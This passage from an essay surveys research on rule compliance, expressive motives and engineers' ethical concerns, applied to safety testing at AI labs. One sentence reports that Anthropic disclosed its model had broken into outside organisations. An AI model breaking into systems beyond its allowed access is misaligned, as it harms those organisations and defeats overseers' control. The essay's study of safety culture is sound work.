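| Gächter and colleagues, first experiment | 28.5% | 56% | 38% |
| Gächter and colleagues, with a later repeat included | 36% | 60% | 47% |
| Suri and colleagues, rule chosen by ChatGPT | 44% | 66% | 57% |
| Suri and colleagues, rule chosen by a person | 47% | 70% | 62% |

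People responded to others' behaviour about equally strongly in all four cases. The cases differed in how many people obeyed when hardly anyone else did. In the last row, compliance has almost no room to decay, since 64% of participants obeyed that rule in the first place. The 38% therefore illustrates how decay works but is a poor forecast for any particular team.

The experiment with visible peers also suggests that 38% is too low. According to the line, only about 25% of people would obey if nobody else did, but 55% waited after watching all six peers jump the light. There are several possible reasons for the gap. Six strangers are weak evidence that almost nobody obeys. The participants were also doing the task for the second time, when obedience was generally higher, and many had not answered the questions about pay, whereas the scenarios stated the earnings from each choice. But these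 participants saw their peers only once, and obedience decays only with repeated exposure. Gächter and colleagues warn that it might fall further if people could keep watching one another.

A straight line could also be too optimistic, because it treats all breaches as equally serious. In *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, many people who saw a minor breach copied it, and a few went further than what they had seen. In simulations, even a small number of people who went further could tip a group from widespread compliance into collective rule-breaking. In a lab, a tester might hear that a colleague ran half the usual attempts and decide to skip the test altogether. If others took that as the new standard, the team could end up far below 38%.

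### From a red light to a safety test

Participants gave up more than half of what they could have earned, but that was only about 50 cents. The experiments did not vary the cost, so they cannot show how quickly obedience would fall if waiting meant losing a weekend's work or a promotion, let alone how many people would risk $2 million in shares, as Daniel Kokotajlo did. The results are more relevant to small routine steps, such as justifying a request for access to model weights.

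The participants were mostly Americans doing small paid tasks online between 2014 and 2018. Age, gender and personality made little difference to whether they obeyed. Gächter and colleagues also cite a related task in five countries, where average compliance was 56%. These findings make it somewhat more likely that AI researchers share the basic tendency. An important difference is that researchers often know enough to judge whether a rule makes sense.

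The experiments give only limited reassurance on this point. More than half of the participants obeyed a rule that had no purpose, but they could have used the 12 seconds only to earn a little more. A researcher who thinks a test is uninformative may want to spend the 24 hours on a more searching one, so concern about harm could become a reason to break the rule. On the other hand, Gächter and colleagues expect respect for rules to matter more where a rule has meaning and people feel morally obliged to follow it, as is true of many safety norms.

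The experiment also had a very clear rule. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, introduced ambiguity by adding a yellow light after nine seconds, three seconds before the green. The rule was still to wait for green, but obedience fell from 58% to 39%. The whole drop came from people who waited through the red light and then went on yellow. They had already paid for nine seconds of waiting and broke the rule to save the equivalent of 15 pence.

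Many safety norms are ambiguous, as a yellow light is. A framework may require a test without settling how many attempts the tester should make, or whether a borderline result counts as crossing a threshold. Molleman and colleagues also found that a yellow light and a peer who moved early reduced compliance no more together than either did alone. The lowest compliance rate in any version was 31%, when both were present. They infer that many people comply until they find an excuse, and that one excuse is enough. If so, a lab that writes clearer rules may gain little as long as staff can still point to a colleague who bends them.

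In the traffic light task, nobody else was waiting for the participants to finish. But a manager sets a launch date and colleagues expect the team to meet it, so respect for rules and the wish to do as others do can both push people to meet the deadline. Half the employees at the energy company had shared passwords, usually to get their assigned work done. The task didn't include this conflict between following a safety rule and finishing assigned work, and that is probably the most serious obstacle to applying its percentages to a frontier lab.

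Colleagues' behaviour is also harder to see in a lab than on the screen. A hurried test and a thorough one can produce similar reports, so researchers often have to guess how careful others are. That may stop some bad examples from spreading, but a researcher who wrongly assumes that everyone cuts corners may start doing so too, even if no colleague actually does.

### Rules set by an AI

As labs automate their tests, engineers may increasingly get instructions from software, such as holding a release until further checks are complete. Suri et al. predicted that people would take such a rule less seriously than one from a colleague, and registered this prediction before running their experiment in December 2025.

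The participants saw 20 coins worth 10 cents each, and one disappeared every second. They could press a button at any time to keep what was left, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus. Waiting took 12 seconds, so it cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Half of the participants read that another American on the same research platform had chosen the rule, and half read that ChatGPT had. Both statements were true. The researchers had asked 291 people whether they would impose the rule, and 28% said yes. They had also asked ChatGPT 100 times, and it said yes 45 times.

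The prediction was wrong. Obedience was 64.3% for the rule from ChatGPT and 63.9% for the rule from a person. A further test ruled out a difference of 6.7 points, the threshold Suri and colleagues had set for a difference large enough to matter. Participants felt less close to ChatGPT (3.9 on an 11-point scale) than to another person (5.7), but this did not make them significantly less likely to obey. In the scenarios about other people's behaviour, participants who felt closer to the rule-setter were more willing to obey, whether it was human or not.

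Whether people follow an arbitrary rule seems to depend little on who set it. *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) found that between 52% and 58% of Americans obeyed such a rule, and that the rule-setter's political party made no meaningful difference. Those who felt more hostile towards the rule-setter's side obeyed somewhat less. A safety team that engineers regard as opponents might therefore lose some compliance, but probably not most of it.

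However, ChatGPT had very little authority in the coin experiment. It had only approved a rule that the researchers wrote, and participants learned of the rule from the researchers' instructions, so many may simply have been obeying the researchers. The rule was also arbitrary, so nobody could say that ChatGPT had got it wrong. An engineer who gets an order from an automated check can question whether the software misread the result, and any past mistakes give the engineer an easy excuse to ignore the order. Suri and colleagues did not test repeated dealings with an AI rule-setter. They suggest that who set a rule may matter more to people when the rule concerns something like safety.

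## What AI practitioners say they value and what they do

In the traffic light task, the threat of losing a donation to charity made little difference to obedience. AI researchers might take harm more seriously, since they understand the systems they work on and can often picture what could go wrong. In surveys, most of them say safety deserves a high priority. There is much less evidence about what they do at work, and most of it comes from software engineers outside the frontier labs.

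### How much priority researchers give to safety

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had a paper accepted at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 68% said that AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority than it did. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, and 23% preferred the reverse.

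Neither result shows what the respondents would give up for safety. A researcher can sincerely want safety to have a higher priority and still expect a funder, an employer or a different kind of specialist to provide it.

"Safety" also means different things to different people. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed a survey to nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked what one thing about AI worried respondents most. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values, and 3% named risks to humanity's existence. So a researcher who wants more safety work may have misinformation in mind rather than tests for deceptive behaviour in a model.

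Respondents could choose only one main worry, so a small percentage for a risk doesn't show that the others dismissed it. Fewer than 8% of the people contacted replied, and 77% of those in the final sample worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents answered two years before Anthropic disclosed that its model had broken into outside organisations, and concern about control may have grown since then.

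*How much of ML research is about AI safety* measures something closer to what researchers do. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading conferences, based on titles and abstracts. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the total in 2019, the year when 68% of researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority, and 8.3% in 2026.

The growth in the share of safety papers since then is hard to attribute to a change in researchers' views. With 68% already in favour in 2019, the share in favour could grow by at most a half, but the share of safety papers grew more than twenty-five-fold. More money, more jobs and more capable models to study probably explain much of this growth. If so, many researchers were willing to work on safety once they could make a career of it, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of what they would do if it required a personal sacrifice.

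### Curiosity and the indifference of colleagues

Researchers might neglect safety partly because they find other things more interesting. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third of them were at the top of their field. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered catastrophic risks from new technology and how to govern them.

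Nathan and Hyams describe an "engineering mindset", a strong drive to understand how things work and to build them. It can displace interest in governance, partly because technical work gives quicker and clearer feedback than politics. One senior AI researcher would have preferred not to think about policy at all, finding it "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said that colleagues knew someone would have to create institutions to control the technology but saw this as someone else's job.

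People with this outlook may still think the risks are important, but they treat governance as a matter of taste, which a scientist is free to ignore. In a lab, the same curiosity could help with some safety work and hinder the rest. For example, a researcher may enjoy finding a new way to make a model misbehave but put off documenting the tenth routine run.

Many interviewees also described themselves as exceptions. They said their colleagues didn't want to be governed or never thought about governance, but they themselves discussed publication rules or the screening of DNA orders in detail. Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, or the colleagues may really be indifferent and the study reached the few scientists who aren't. The second explanation is quite possible, because Nathan and Hyams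 found some of the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and people who aren't interested in policy are unlikely to agree to an hour-long interview about it.

In the traffic light experiments, people were more willing to obey the light when they believed that others disapproved of jumping it. If AI researchers underestimate their colleagues' concern about safety, a lab could improve compliance just by publishing what its staff think. If the colleagues are indifferent, publishing their views would reduce compliance. An anonymous survey could show which is true by asking staff for their own view and their guess at the average view.

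The interviewees were often interested in the governance of a neighbouring field rather than their own. One researcher who had seen safety norms develop in DNA synthesis was amazed that protein design had none. Nathan and Hyams worry that the people who can steer a technology at an early stage are often not interested in doing so, while those who are interested work on something else. A frontier lab could have the same problem if the engineers training a model leave safety concerns to a policy team that cannot slow them down.

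Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are. Nathan and Hyams submitted their study in January 2021, so the interviews predate ChatGPT. The interviews were also about governance, and a researcher who finds policy tedious may still be careful with a test.

### Engineers who saw a problem

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied people who did have ethical concerns. In 2022 they surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 of them, asking whether they had ever had such concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, and what happened next. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

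How employers responded to a concern depended heavily on how much it threatened their plans. One engineer experienced both extremes. When he raised a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, his employer, already nervous after some well-publicised accidents, investigated thoroughly and found a data entry mistake. In another job, a client wanted him to round off the map coordinates of houses, which would have stopped some owners from getting flood insurance. He suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

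This is only one person's recollection, but a useful comparison because the engineer was the same both times. He had lost belongings in a flood, so he probably cared at least as much about the insurance as about the cranes. He failed the second time because the people above him did not want the problem fixed.

Money and immigration status also affected what people felt able to do. One interviewee could afford to act because of a life insurance payment after his father's death. Another pointed out that Indian engineers on US work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find a new job quickly. Some respondents found it harder to raise a concern when their boss was friendly.

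Some practitioners with ethical concerns got their way by making practical arguments. One machine learning researcher was worried about bias and surveillance in software that identifies people from pictures. He told managers the team was too short-staffed to build it and persuaded them to switch to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. A tester at a lab could similarly argue that a fault will embarrass the company after launch, but this approach works only while the safe choice also looks good for business.

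Widder and colleagues advertised for participants on social media, programming forums and channels about software ethics, so people without concerns had little reason to take part. The study can't show how many engineers have concerns, or how many of the engineers who do are powerless. The participants may also remember being overruled more readily than giving in. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a Big Tech company at the time, and he described no concerns about his work there.

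*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, recruited 217 software practitioners without seeking out people with ethical concerns. It found them through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The survey defined an ethical concern as any practice, decision or feature that could harm users or society. This covers poor access for disabled users as well as spying on them, so the 38% doesn't show how many were asked to build something dangerous. The survey also had no question about whether the 68 did the work.

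It did ask about power. The 123 people who saw ethical issues in their employer's software answered some further questions:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could you intervene when you noticed an issue? | Rarely or never | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Did you give your views to more senior colleagues? | Rarely or never | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Did sharing your views influence the product? | Rarely or never | 31 of 116 (27%) |

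Most of these people reported having at least some influence. The engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues sound more helpless, perhaps because people whose concerns were quickly resolved had less to say about them. But the survey probably overstates influence at a typical Western technology company, because about a third of the respondents lived in Africa, and respondents there tended to report more influence than those in richer countries.

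People who shared their views more often were also more likely to say that these views affected the product. Olson and colleagues suggest that employees who are ignored may stop speaking up. Persistence may also bring influence, or an open-minded manager may both encourage people to speak up and act on what they say. If employees do stop speaking up because they are ignored, a lab could mistake their silence for a lack of concern.

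### What people say they would do

In mid-2024, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025, *A New Digital Divide?*) surveyed 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area by smartphone, asking about going along with something harmful. Of these developers, 74% said they would build a feature that restricts people's freedoms, while 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

The question was hypothetical. It began, "If you felt pressure to restrict certain human freedoms or liberties in your work", and gave the example of a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. The 74% figure therefore reflects what developers predicted they would do, not how many had built such a feature. They could also have had a respectable motive, since many security features are worth having even though they could be misused.

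Some of the 74% might have objected before doing the work. Miklian and Hoelscher mention that over half of the developers at social media companies chose "I would do it without significant objection", which implies that the survey distinguished willing from reluctant compliance. The paper doesn't give that breakdown for the whole sample or include the full questionnaire. The sample was also not representative. Respondents may have tried to give a respectable answer, in which case the true share who would comply could be higher than 74%.

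More than half of the same sample regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Their regret is evidence of concern, but the concern may have come after the work was finished. People can regret a project they lacked the power to stop, or one whose effects they considered too late.

An obvious response is to remind people of their principles before they decide. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the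 culture was based on strong ethical standards.

Everyone then considered 11 scenarios, most based on real dilemmas about matters such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of these choices, for either students or professionals.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an inspection. It is the closest of the 11 to AI safety testing, because the harm comes from defeating a test. These are the numbers who would create the test-evading software:

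| Group | Read the code | Did not read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the professionals in this scenario, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so the code might have reduced cheating by more than 10 points undetected. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the result shows that a detailed code added little to a general statement, not that both were useless.

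Altogether, 42 of the 105 professionals would have written the software. Yet 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, so at least 37 people gave both answers. They could not be fired for choosing the honest option in a questionnaire, which suggests that their concern was weak, although they may have answered with a real employer's reaction in mind.

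In the same experiment, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories. None of them would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that a well-known case may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But they did not choose at random who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways. A lab could run a better test by showing a random half of its testers an account of a past failure before they start work.

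### Weak concern or too little power

People may fail to act on their stated values because they don't care very much, or because they care a great deal but can't do anything. The decision rule from earlier shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In the worked example, concern for the harm averted was worth 2 hours of the researcher's time. The researcher could be someone who would give up only 2 hours to prevent the harm for certain, or someone who would give up 20 hours to do so but thinks an objection has only a one-in-ten chance of changing anything (20 × 0.1 = 2).

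Suppose that objecting takes 24 hours, as the test did, and that the other motives still add up to 17. Both people's totals are then 19, less than 24, so they stay quiet. If the lab promised to act on every objection, the second person's total would rise to 37 and they would speak up, but the first person's would stay at 19. Training or a different hiring policy might help with the first person but would not help with the second.

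How each study recruited its participants partly determined which explanation it supports. Widder and colleagues looked for people with concerns and found that these people lacked power. Nathan and Hyams interviewed mostly senior people, who have more power than most, and some said they would rather get on with the science. Both explanations could be true of the people studied.

Lack of power probably explains why practitioners stay silent about big decisions better than it explains careless work on their own tasks. The engineer with the insurance problem needed a client and a manager to agree. But a tester who tries only once to draw out a model's dangerous ability, when ten tries would be better, can usually make the other nine without anyone's agreement. The exception is when the company allows too little time, as OpenAI's testers complained in 2025.

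Some people may be concerned and have the authority to act, but not know what to do. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, describe interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. Developers sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way of addressing them in their products. For example, they recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. A frontier lab's safety framework should reduce this problem, at least for risks the lab already tests for.

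The best way to distinguish weak concern from lack of power would be to change people's power and see what they do. A lab could let randomly chosen teams delay a launch by a week without justifying it. If those teams used the week to test more thoroughly, they must have cared already. If they never used it, weak concern would be more likely, though they might also have feared annoying their colleagues. Researchers could also study choices that need no permission, such as how many attempts testers make beyond the required minimum. Letting testers give up part of a bonus to pay for another round of tests would measure concern more convincingly than asking them whether safety matters.

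None of these studies reports separate results for frontier-lab staff. Most developers in Miklian and Hoelscher's survey worked for firms with more than 1,000 employees, but few such firms train the most capable AI models. Some surveys do cover frontier-lab staff, but on the narrower question of reporting problems. These staff could easily differ from other engineers. Some joined because they were worried about AI. Lab staff also have scarce skills that give them bargaining power, but their equity may give them more to lose.

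The labs already have useful records, such as logs of how many attempts each tester made and how close the launch was. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 allows a natural comparison between testing with more and less time pressure. If its testers went further beyond the minimum during the delay, a shortage of time had been holding them back. But Anthropic also moved staff onto safety work during those weeks, so some of the extra testing would only be people doing what the company asked.

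## Acting to express one's values

Someone who badly wants to prevent a harm may still keep quiet if objecting has only a one-in-ten chance of changing anything, but some people object at much worse odds. They may have an expressive motive (E in the decision rule), a wish to show what they stand for. Economists have studied this motive mainly in elections, where one person's vote almost never decides the result.

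### Why anyone votes

*Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that a single vote had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. A voter who would have been $6,000 better off under one candidate could therefore expect to gain a hundredth of a cent by voting, which is too little to justify the walk to the polling station.

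In 1984 Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compared voting to cheering for a sports team. Fans cheer to show loyalty, and few think their own cheers will win the match. Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed the idea in *Democracy and Decision* (1993), which describes the expressive side of voting as action "undertaken for its own sake".

The practical value of an act is the benefit of the result multiplied by the chance that the act brings it about, so it shrinks towards zero as the chance does. The satisfaction of having taken a side doesn't depend on that chance. When an act is very unlikely to affect the result, this satisfaction is nearly all the person gains from it, and it may outweigh a loss that the practical value never could.

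The same thing can happen with a safety objection that takes a researcher 24 hours. In the worked example, respect for the rule and colleagues' approval were together worth 14 hours. Suppose that expressing who they are by objecting is worth another 10 hours to the researcher, and the one-in-ten chance of success is worth 2. The total is 26 hours, so they object. If success becomes impossible, the total falls to 24, which is still just enough.

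However, acting against long odds doesn't prove that someone is acting to express their values. If a voter thinks the better president is worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, the total benefit is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth $500. Similarly, a researcher who believes an AI disaster could kill millions of people may think a tiny chance of preventing it is well worth losing a job.

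Concern for the result is easier to rule out as a motive when the result is already known. Tyran and Wagner describe a study of French overseas territories, where people could still vote in a presidential election after hearing the exit polls from the mainland. The news reduced turnout by about 11%, but many people still voted. They could not have expected to change the outcome, though some may have voted out of duty, which is closer to respecting a rule than to expressing one's values.

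### Standing for something, and learning who one is

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that an act can stand for something larger, and that people then give the act some of the value of what it stands for. He called this value symbolic utility. For example, a one-line objection in a meeting might stand for honesty in science. Nozick thought a rational person could count symbolic utility alongside an act's results.

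The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole assume that people are uncertain about their own character. People can't directly observe how honest they are, but they can remember what they did and treat it as evidence. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2011 model, each kind act makes a person more confident of being good. Economists call this self-signalling. *Self-signaling in voting* (Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues, 2024) uses this model.

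Hillman (2009), in *Expressive behavior in economics and politics*, counts the pleasure of confirming an identity as a benefit, alongside money and safety. The identity may please the person or please others, and the two can conflict. In Hillman's example, an author who thinks a paper is fine rewrites it to satisfy the reviewers, gaining their approval but losing some self-respect. A tester who softens a warning to stay popular with the launch team likewise gives up some self-respect for approval.

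Unlike people with an expressive motive, those who only want a harm prevented are just as happy if a colleague prevents it, and they lose interest in an act once they learn it won't help. An expressive motive also differs from respect for rules. Many people waited at the traffic light although the rule had no purpose, but people express their values only through acts that mean something to them. An expressive motive can also lead people to do more than a rule requires, or to break a rule in protest.

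Critics have complained that explanations based on expressive motives are ad hoc, because they can account for any puzzling act after the fact. Borah (2019), in *Voting Expressively*, responds by deriving expressive behaviour from people's wish to see their own choices as moral. Brennan and Lomasky's theory provides a better answer, because it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false.

### The price of a gesture

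People who get satisfaction from an act should do it more often when they give up less by doing it. Economists call this the low-cost theory of expressive voting, and its standard example comes from Gordon Tullock's *The Charity of the Uncharitable* (1971). In the example, people vote on whether to take $100 from everyone and give it to charity. One voter would never donate $100 alone but would get $5 worth of satisfaction from voting yes. The vote costs this person $100 only if it decides the result, so they vote yes whenever the chance of that is below 5%. In a large electorate, everyone like this votes yes, and each pays $100 that they would not have donated alone.

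Hillman reduces the problem to two taxpayers who must both agree before either has to pay. Voting yes gives each a satisfaction of 1, and the payment costs each of them 2. Each does best by voting yes while the other votes no. If both vote yes, each ends up at minus 1.

An employee at a frontier lab could be in a similar position when signing a call for the whole industry to slow down. If a slowdown would take $1 million off the value of her shares, and her signature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing it about, her expected loss from signing is $10. She may sincerely want the slowdown, but her signature alone is weak evidence that she would accept losing $1 million.

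A safety test is different because the tester loses the 24 hours whether or not the test finds a fault. A low chance of finding one makes the test less useful but doesn't reduce the time lost. The low-cost theory therefore predicts that researchers at a lab will sign many letters but run fewer thorough tests.

### Experiments with money and votes

*Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) provides the best-known evidence for the low-cost theory. The experimenters placed 104 people in groups of 4 to 24. Active voters could choose an option that paid them more, or one that was fairer and gave the group more in total. They could also abstain and avoid a voting fee. The experimenters then picked one active voter at random and carried out that person's choice, so people knew the chance that their own vote would count, which ranged from 9% to 100%.

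As the chance fell, a larger share of voters chose the fair option. But selfish votes fell faster than fair votes rose, so part of the change came from self-interested people who stopped voting. The fair option never received half of the votes.

Tyran reached a different conclusion in *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (2002; journal version 2004). In classroom experiments in Switzerland and Austria, 220 students each received about $10 and voted on whether to donate it to charity. If the vote passed, everyone had to donate in one version of the experiment, but only those who had voted yes had to in the other.

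In the first version, a student who expected the proposal to pass would lose the money however they voted, so voting yes cost nothing, whereas in the second version it cost $10. According to the low-cost theory, more students should have voted yes in the first version, but Tyran found no significant difference. He also varied the share of yes votes needed to pass the proposal, from 1% to 99%, and paid students for correctly guessing how others would vote. Students who expected more support from others were more likely to vote yes.

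Tyran concluded that expressive voting is common, but that people's expectations about other voters change its benefits rather than its costs. Supporting a good cause, like cheering, may be more rewarding when others join in. Tyran measured the students' expectations rather than assigning them at random, so another possible explanation is that generous students assumed others were generous too. If Tyran is right, an open letter should attract more signatures as the list grows, even though each new name makes less difference.

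Other experiments haven't settled the matter. Alastair Fischer gave 82 students a chance to keep 200 Australian dollars or donate it, under eight different voting rules. Sixty-two made the same choice under all eight. Among the other 20, votes for charity depended on whether the vote could affect the result. Moses Shayo and Alon Harel had 360 people vote on how to divide $50. Among voters with money at stake, 29% chose an equal split when they had a 24% chance of deciding the result, and 40% did when the chance was 0.01%. The difference was only weakly significant. People with no money at stake chose the equal split at least 75% of the time, so self-interest seems to explain most of the reluctance to share.

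Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad had 459 people vote, in groups of nine, on whether to equalise sums of $5, $10 and $15. Almost half of the choices favoured equality, and the chance of being decisive made no difference. Of the nine studies Tyran and Wagner count, two clearly support the low-cost theory, three support it weakly and four do not support it. More recently, *Counting on my vote not counting* (Ginzburg and Lekfuangfu, 2022) reported a laboratory experiment in which larger committees, and rules that made a proposal harder to pass, raised support for a charitable donation, as the theory predicts.

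Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. Feddersen and colleagues told people the exact chance that their vote would count, whereas people in a normal election rarely think about it. Picking one voter to decide the outcome also makes that person solely responsible for it, which may encourage fairness. But Kamenica and Egan Brad tried both picking one voter and majority voting, and neither gave the predicted result.

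The experiments therefore show that many people will vote for a worthy cause at some expected cost to themselves. It is much less certain that they do so more often when the expected cost is lower, at least for stakes of a few dollars. So a lab can't assume that its staff will express their values only when doing so has no consequences.

### Self-image in a Swiss referendum

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested self-signalling in a real vote. In November 2018 the Swiss voted on subsidies for farmers who left their animals' horns on. Supporters called it a matter of animal dignity. Opponents replied that farmers might tie up horned cows to stop them hurting one another, so the animals could be no better off.

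The researchers sent randomly chosen voters a true message about research linking kindness to animals with kindness to people. In short, it said that "good-hearted people tend to be good to animals". This made a yes vote better evidence of a good heart, without giving anyone a reason to think that the subsidies would work.

Among the 768 people who later reported how they had voted, 40.0% of those who received this message voted yes, compared with 36.4% of those who received no message. After adjusting for earlier attitudes and other characteristics, Mechtenberg and colleagues estimated the effect at 6.8 percentage points. A weaker message, that people who care about animals are not necessarily kind-hearted, had no significant effect.

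The first message did not change which arguments people chose to read, but it made them find the arguments in favour more convincing. In safety work, testers who like to think of themselves as careful may run a good test even if nobody else will ever look at it, but they may also be too ready to believe that the test was good.

The votes were self-reported, and some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Voters also gave up almost nothing by voting, so the result doesn't show that people would sacrifice a weekend to maintain their self-image.

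### Signatures, routine checks and professional pride

If researchers act partly to express their values, they should prefer visible acts, such as signing a statement, to unseen ones, such as writing a test report that may go unread. Hillman notes that Fischer's students voted for charity more often when others could see them do it. Comparing signatures with reports is a poor test of the prediction, though, because signing usually takes minutes. A researcher willing to spend at most 3 hours expressing their values would sign a statement but would not run a 24-hour test for that reason alone, even if both were equally visible.

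Being seen by others may not be essential either. Mechtenberg and colleagues told some voters that they would later have to discuss their vote in an online chat, and this had no detectable effect on how they voted. Several people signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously, so they gained little public credit. They may have wanted to tell themselves that they had signed, or simply wanted the letter to succeed. Writing a report can also matter to the person who wrote it, even if nobody reads it.

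Expressive motives should also favour a single stand over a routine check. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement said something about him that the fortieth justified request for access to model weights could not. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why, and also where the prediction goes wrong. Suppose that a researcher thinks it equally likely that they are a careful or a careless person, and updates this belief after each act:

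| Act | Careful people who do it | Careless people who do it | Belief in being careful after doing it | Belief after not doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an unsafe assignment | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Routine check in a quiet month | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| Routine check just before a launch | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

Refusing the assignment raises the researcher's confidence that they are careful from 50% to 92%. Doing the routine check in a quiet month barely changes that confidence, since nearly everyone does the check. But skipping the check lowers it to 17%, because careful people almost never skip it without an excuse. So self-image can still motivate researchers to do routine checks, because they don't want to find out that they are careless.

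Just before a launch, even careful people often skip the check, so skipping it reveals much less about a person's values. Participants in the experiment by Molleman and colleagues had a similar excuse when they moved on yellow. If so, the wish to express one's values supports routine diligence least when a lab most needs it. Nozick offers a partial remedy, which is that someone who adopts a principle can treat each act as standing for all the others. A tester whose principle is never to sign off an incomplete test therefore has more to lose by skipping one, even in a busy week.

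Less evidence supports the prediction that people favour acts that fit their professional identity. Hillman argues that economics students often behave more selfishly in experiments because they have come to see themselves as rational and competitive, although selfish people may also be more likely to choose economics. The code of ethics that McNamara and colleagues tested made no measurable difference to developers' choices, perhaps because the code is not part of how developers see themselves.

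AI researchers may have several professional identities. A researcher who identifies as a scientist may take pride in trying to disprove their own safety claim but resent filling in an access form. An engineer who takes pride in shipping on time could express that identity by cutting a safety test short.

### Whether one good act excuses the next lapse

Researchers who have signed a public letter might feel that they have proved themselves, and so become less careful. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In an early experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave some students a chance to reject openly sexist statements. Those students were then more willing to say that a man would be better suited to a stereotypically male job.

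Later evidence for moral licensing is weaker. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Irene Blanken and colleagues repeated experiments in which people had given less to charity or cooperated less after writing about their own good traits. None of the three attempts, the largest with 940 people, found the effect. The following year, Blanken and two colleagues pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed those studies in 2019 to allow for journals' preference for positive results. One method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to about zero.

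A later meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found much more licensing when someone had observed the first good act than when nobody had. If that holds at work, researchers would be more likely to excuse their own later lapses after taking a public stand than after running a careful test that nobody saw. But these studies mostly involve small choices made minutes apart, and none followed AI researchers from a signed letter to their next safety test. A lab that discouraged open letters for fear of licensing would be acting on very little evidence.

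### The charge of mere display

Hillman's theory partly supports the complaint that expressive acts are only for show. He calls such an act deceptive when people do it only because it won't affect the outcome. He also describes a traveller who meets a child selling trinkets during school hours. A companion points out that buying them will encourage her parents to keep her out of school. The traveller agrees, but secretly buys some later and eventually throws them away. The traveller wanted to have been generous, regardless of the effect on the child.

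The charge is strongest against acts that require little sacrifice and change nothing. It doesn't fit Kokotajlo, who expected his refusal to cost most of his family's wealth. It also doesn't fit most of the behaviour in Tyran's experiment. By Hillman's account, 46% of the students always voted against giving and 14% always voted for it, so only 40% changed their votes with the circumstances. Hillman himself concludes that the students who gave were expressing generosity by actually giving.

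Even a gesture can have practical effects if other people see it. Others' disapproval mattered at the traffic light, and a worried engineer could similarly learn from a list of names that colleagues share the worry, whatever their reasons for signing.

The more serious problem is that expressive value doesn't depend on whether an act is useful. This keeps people going when they have little hope of success, but it can also keep a tester running a test that finds no faults. A lab could reduce this danger by putting testers' names on their reports and telling them which faults they caught or missed in each, so that they take pride in testing well and not just in testing. Paying a bonus for each report might undermine that pride, because a paid act is weaker evidence of character.

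## When rewards and penalties help and when they backfire

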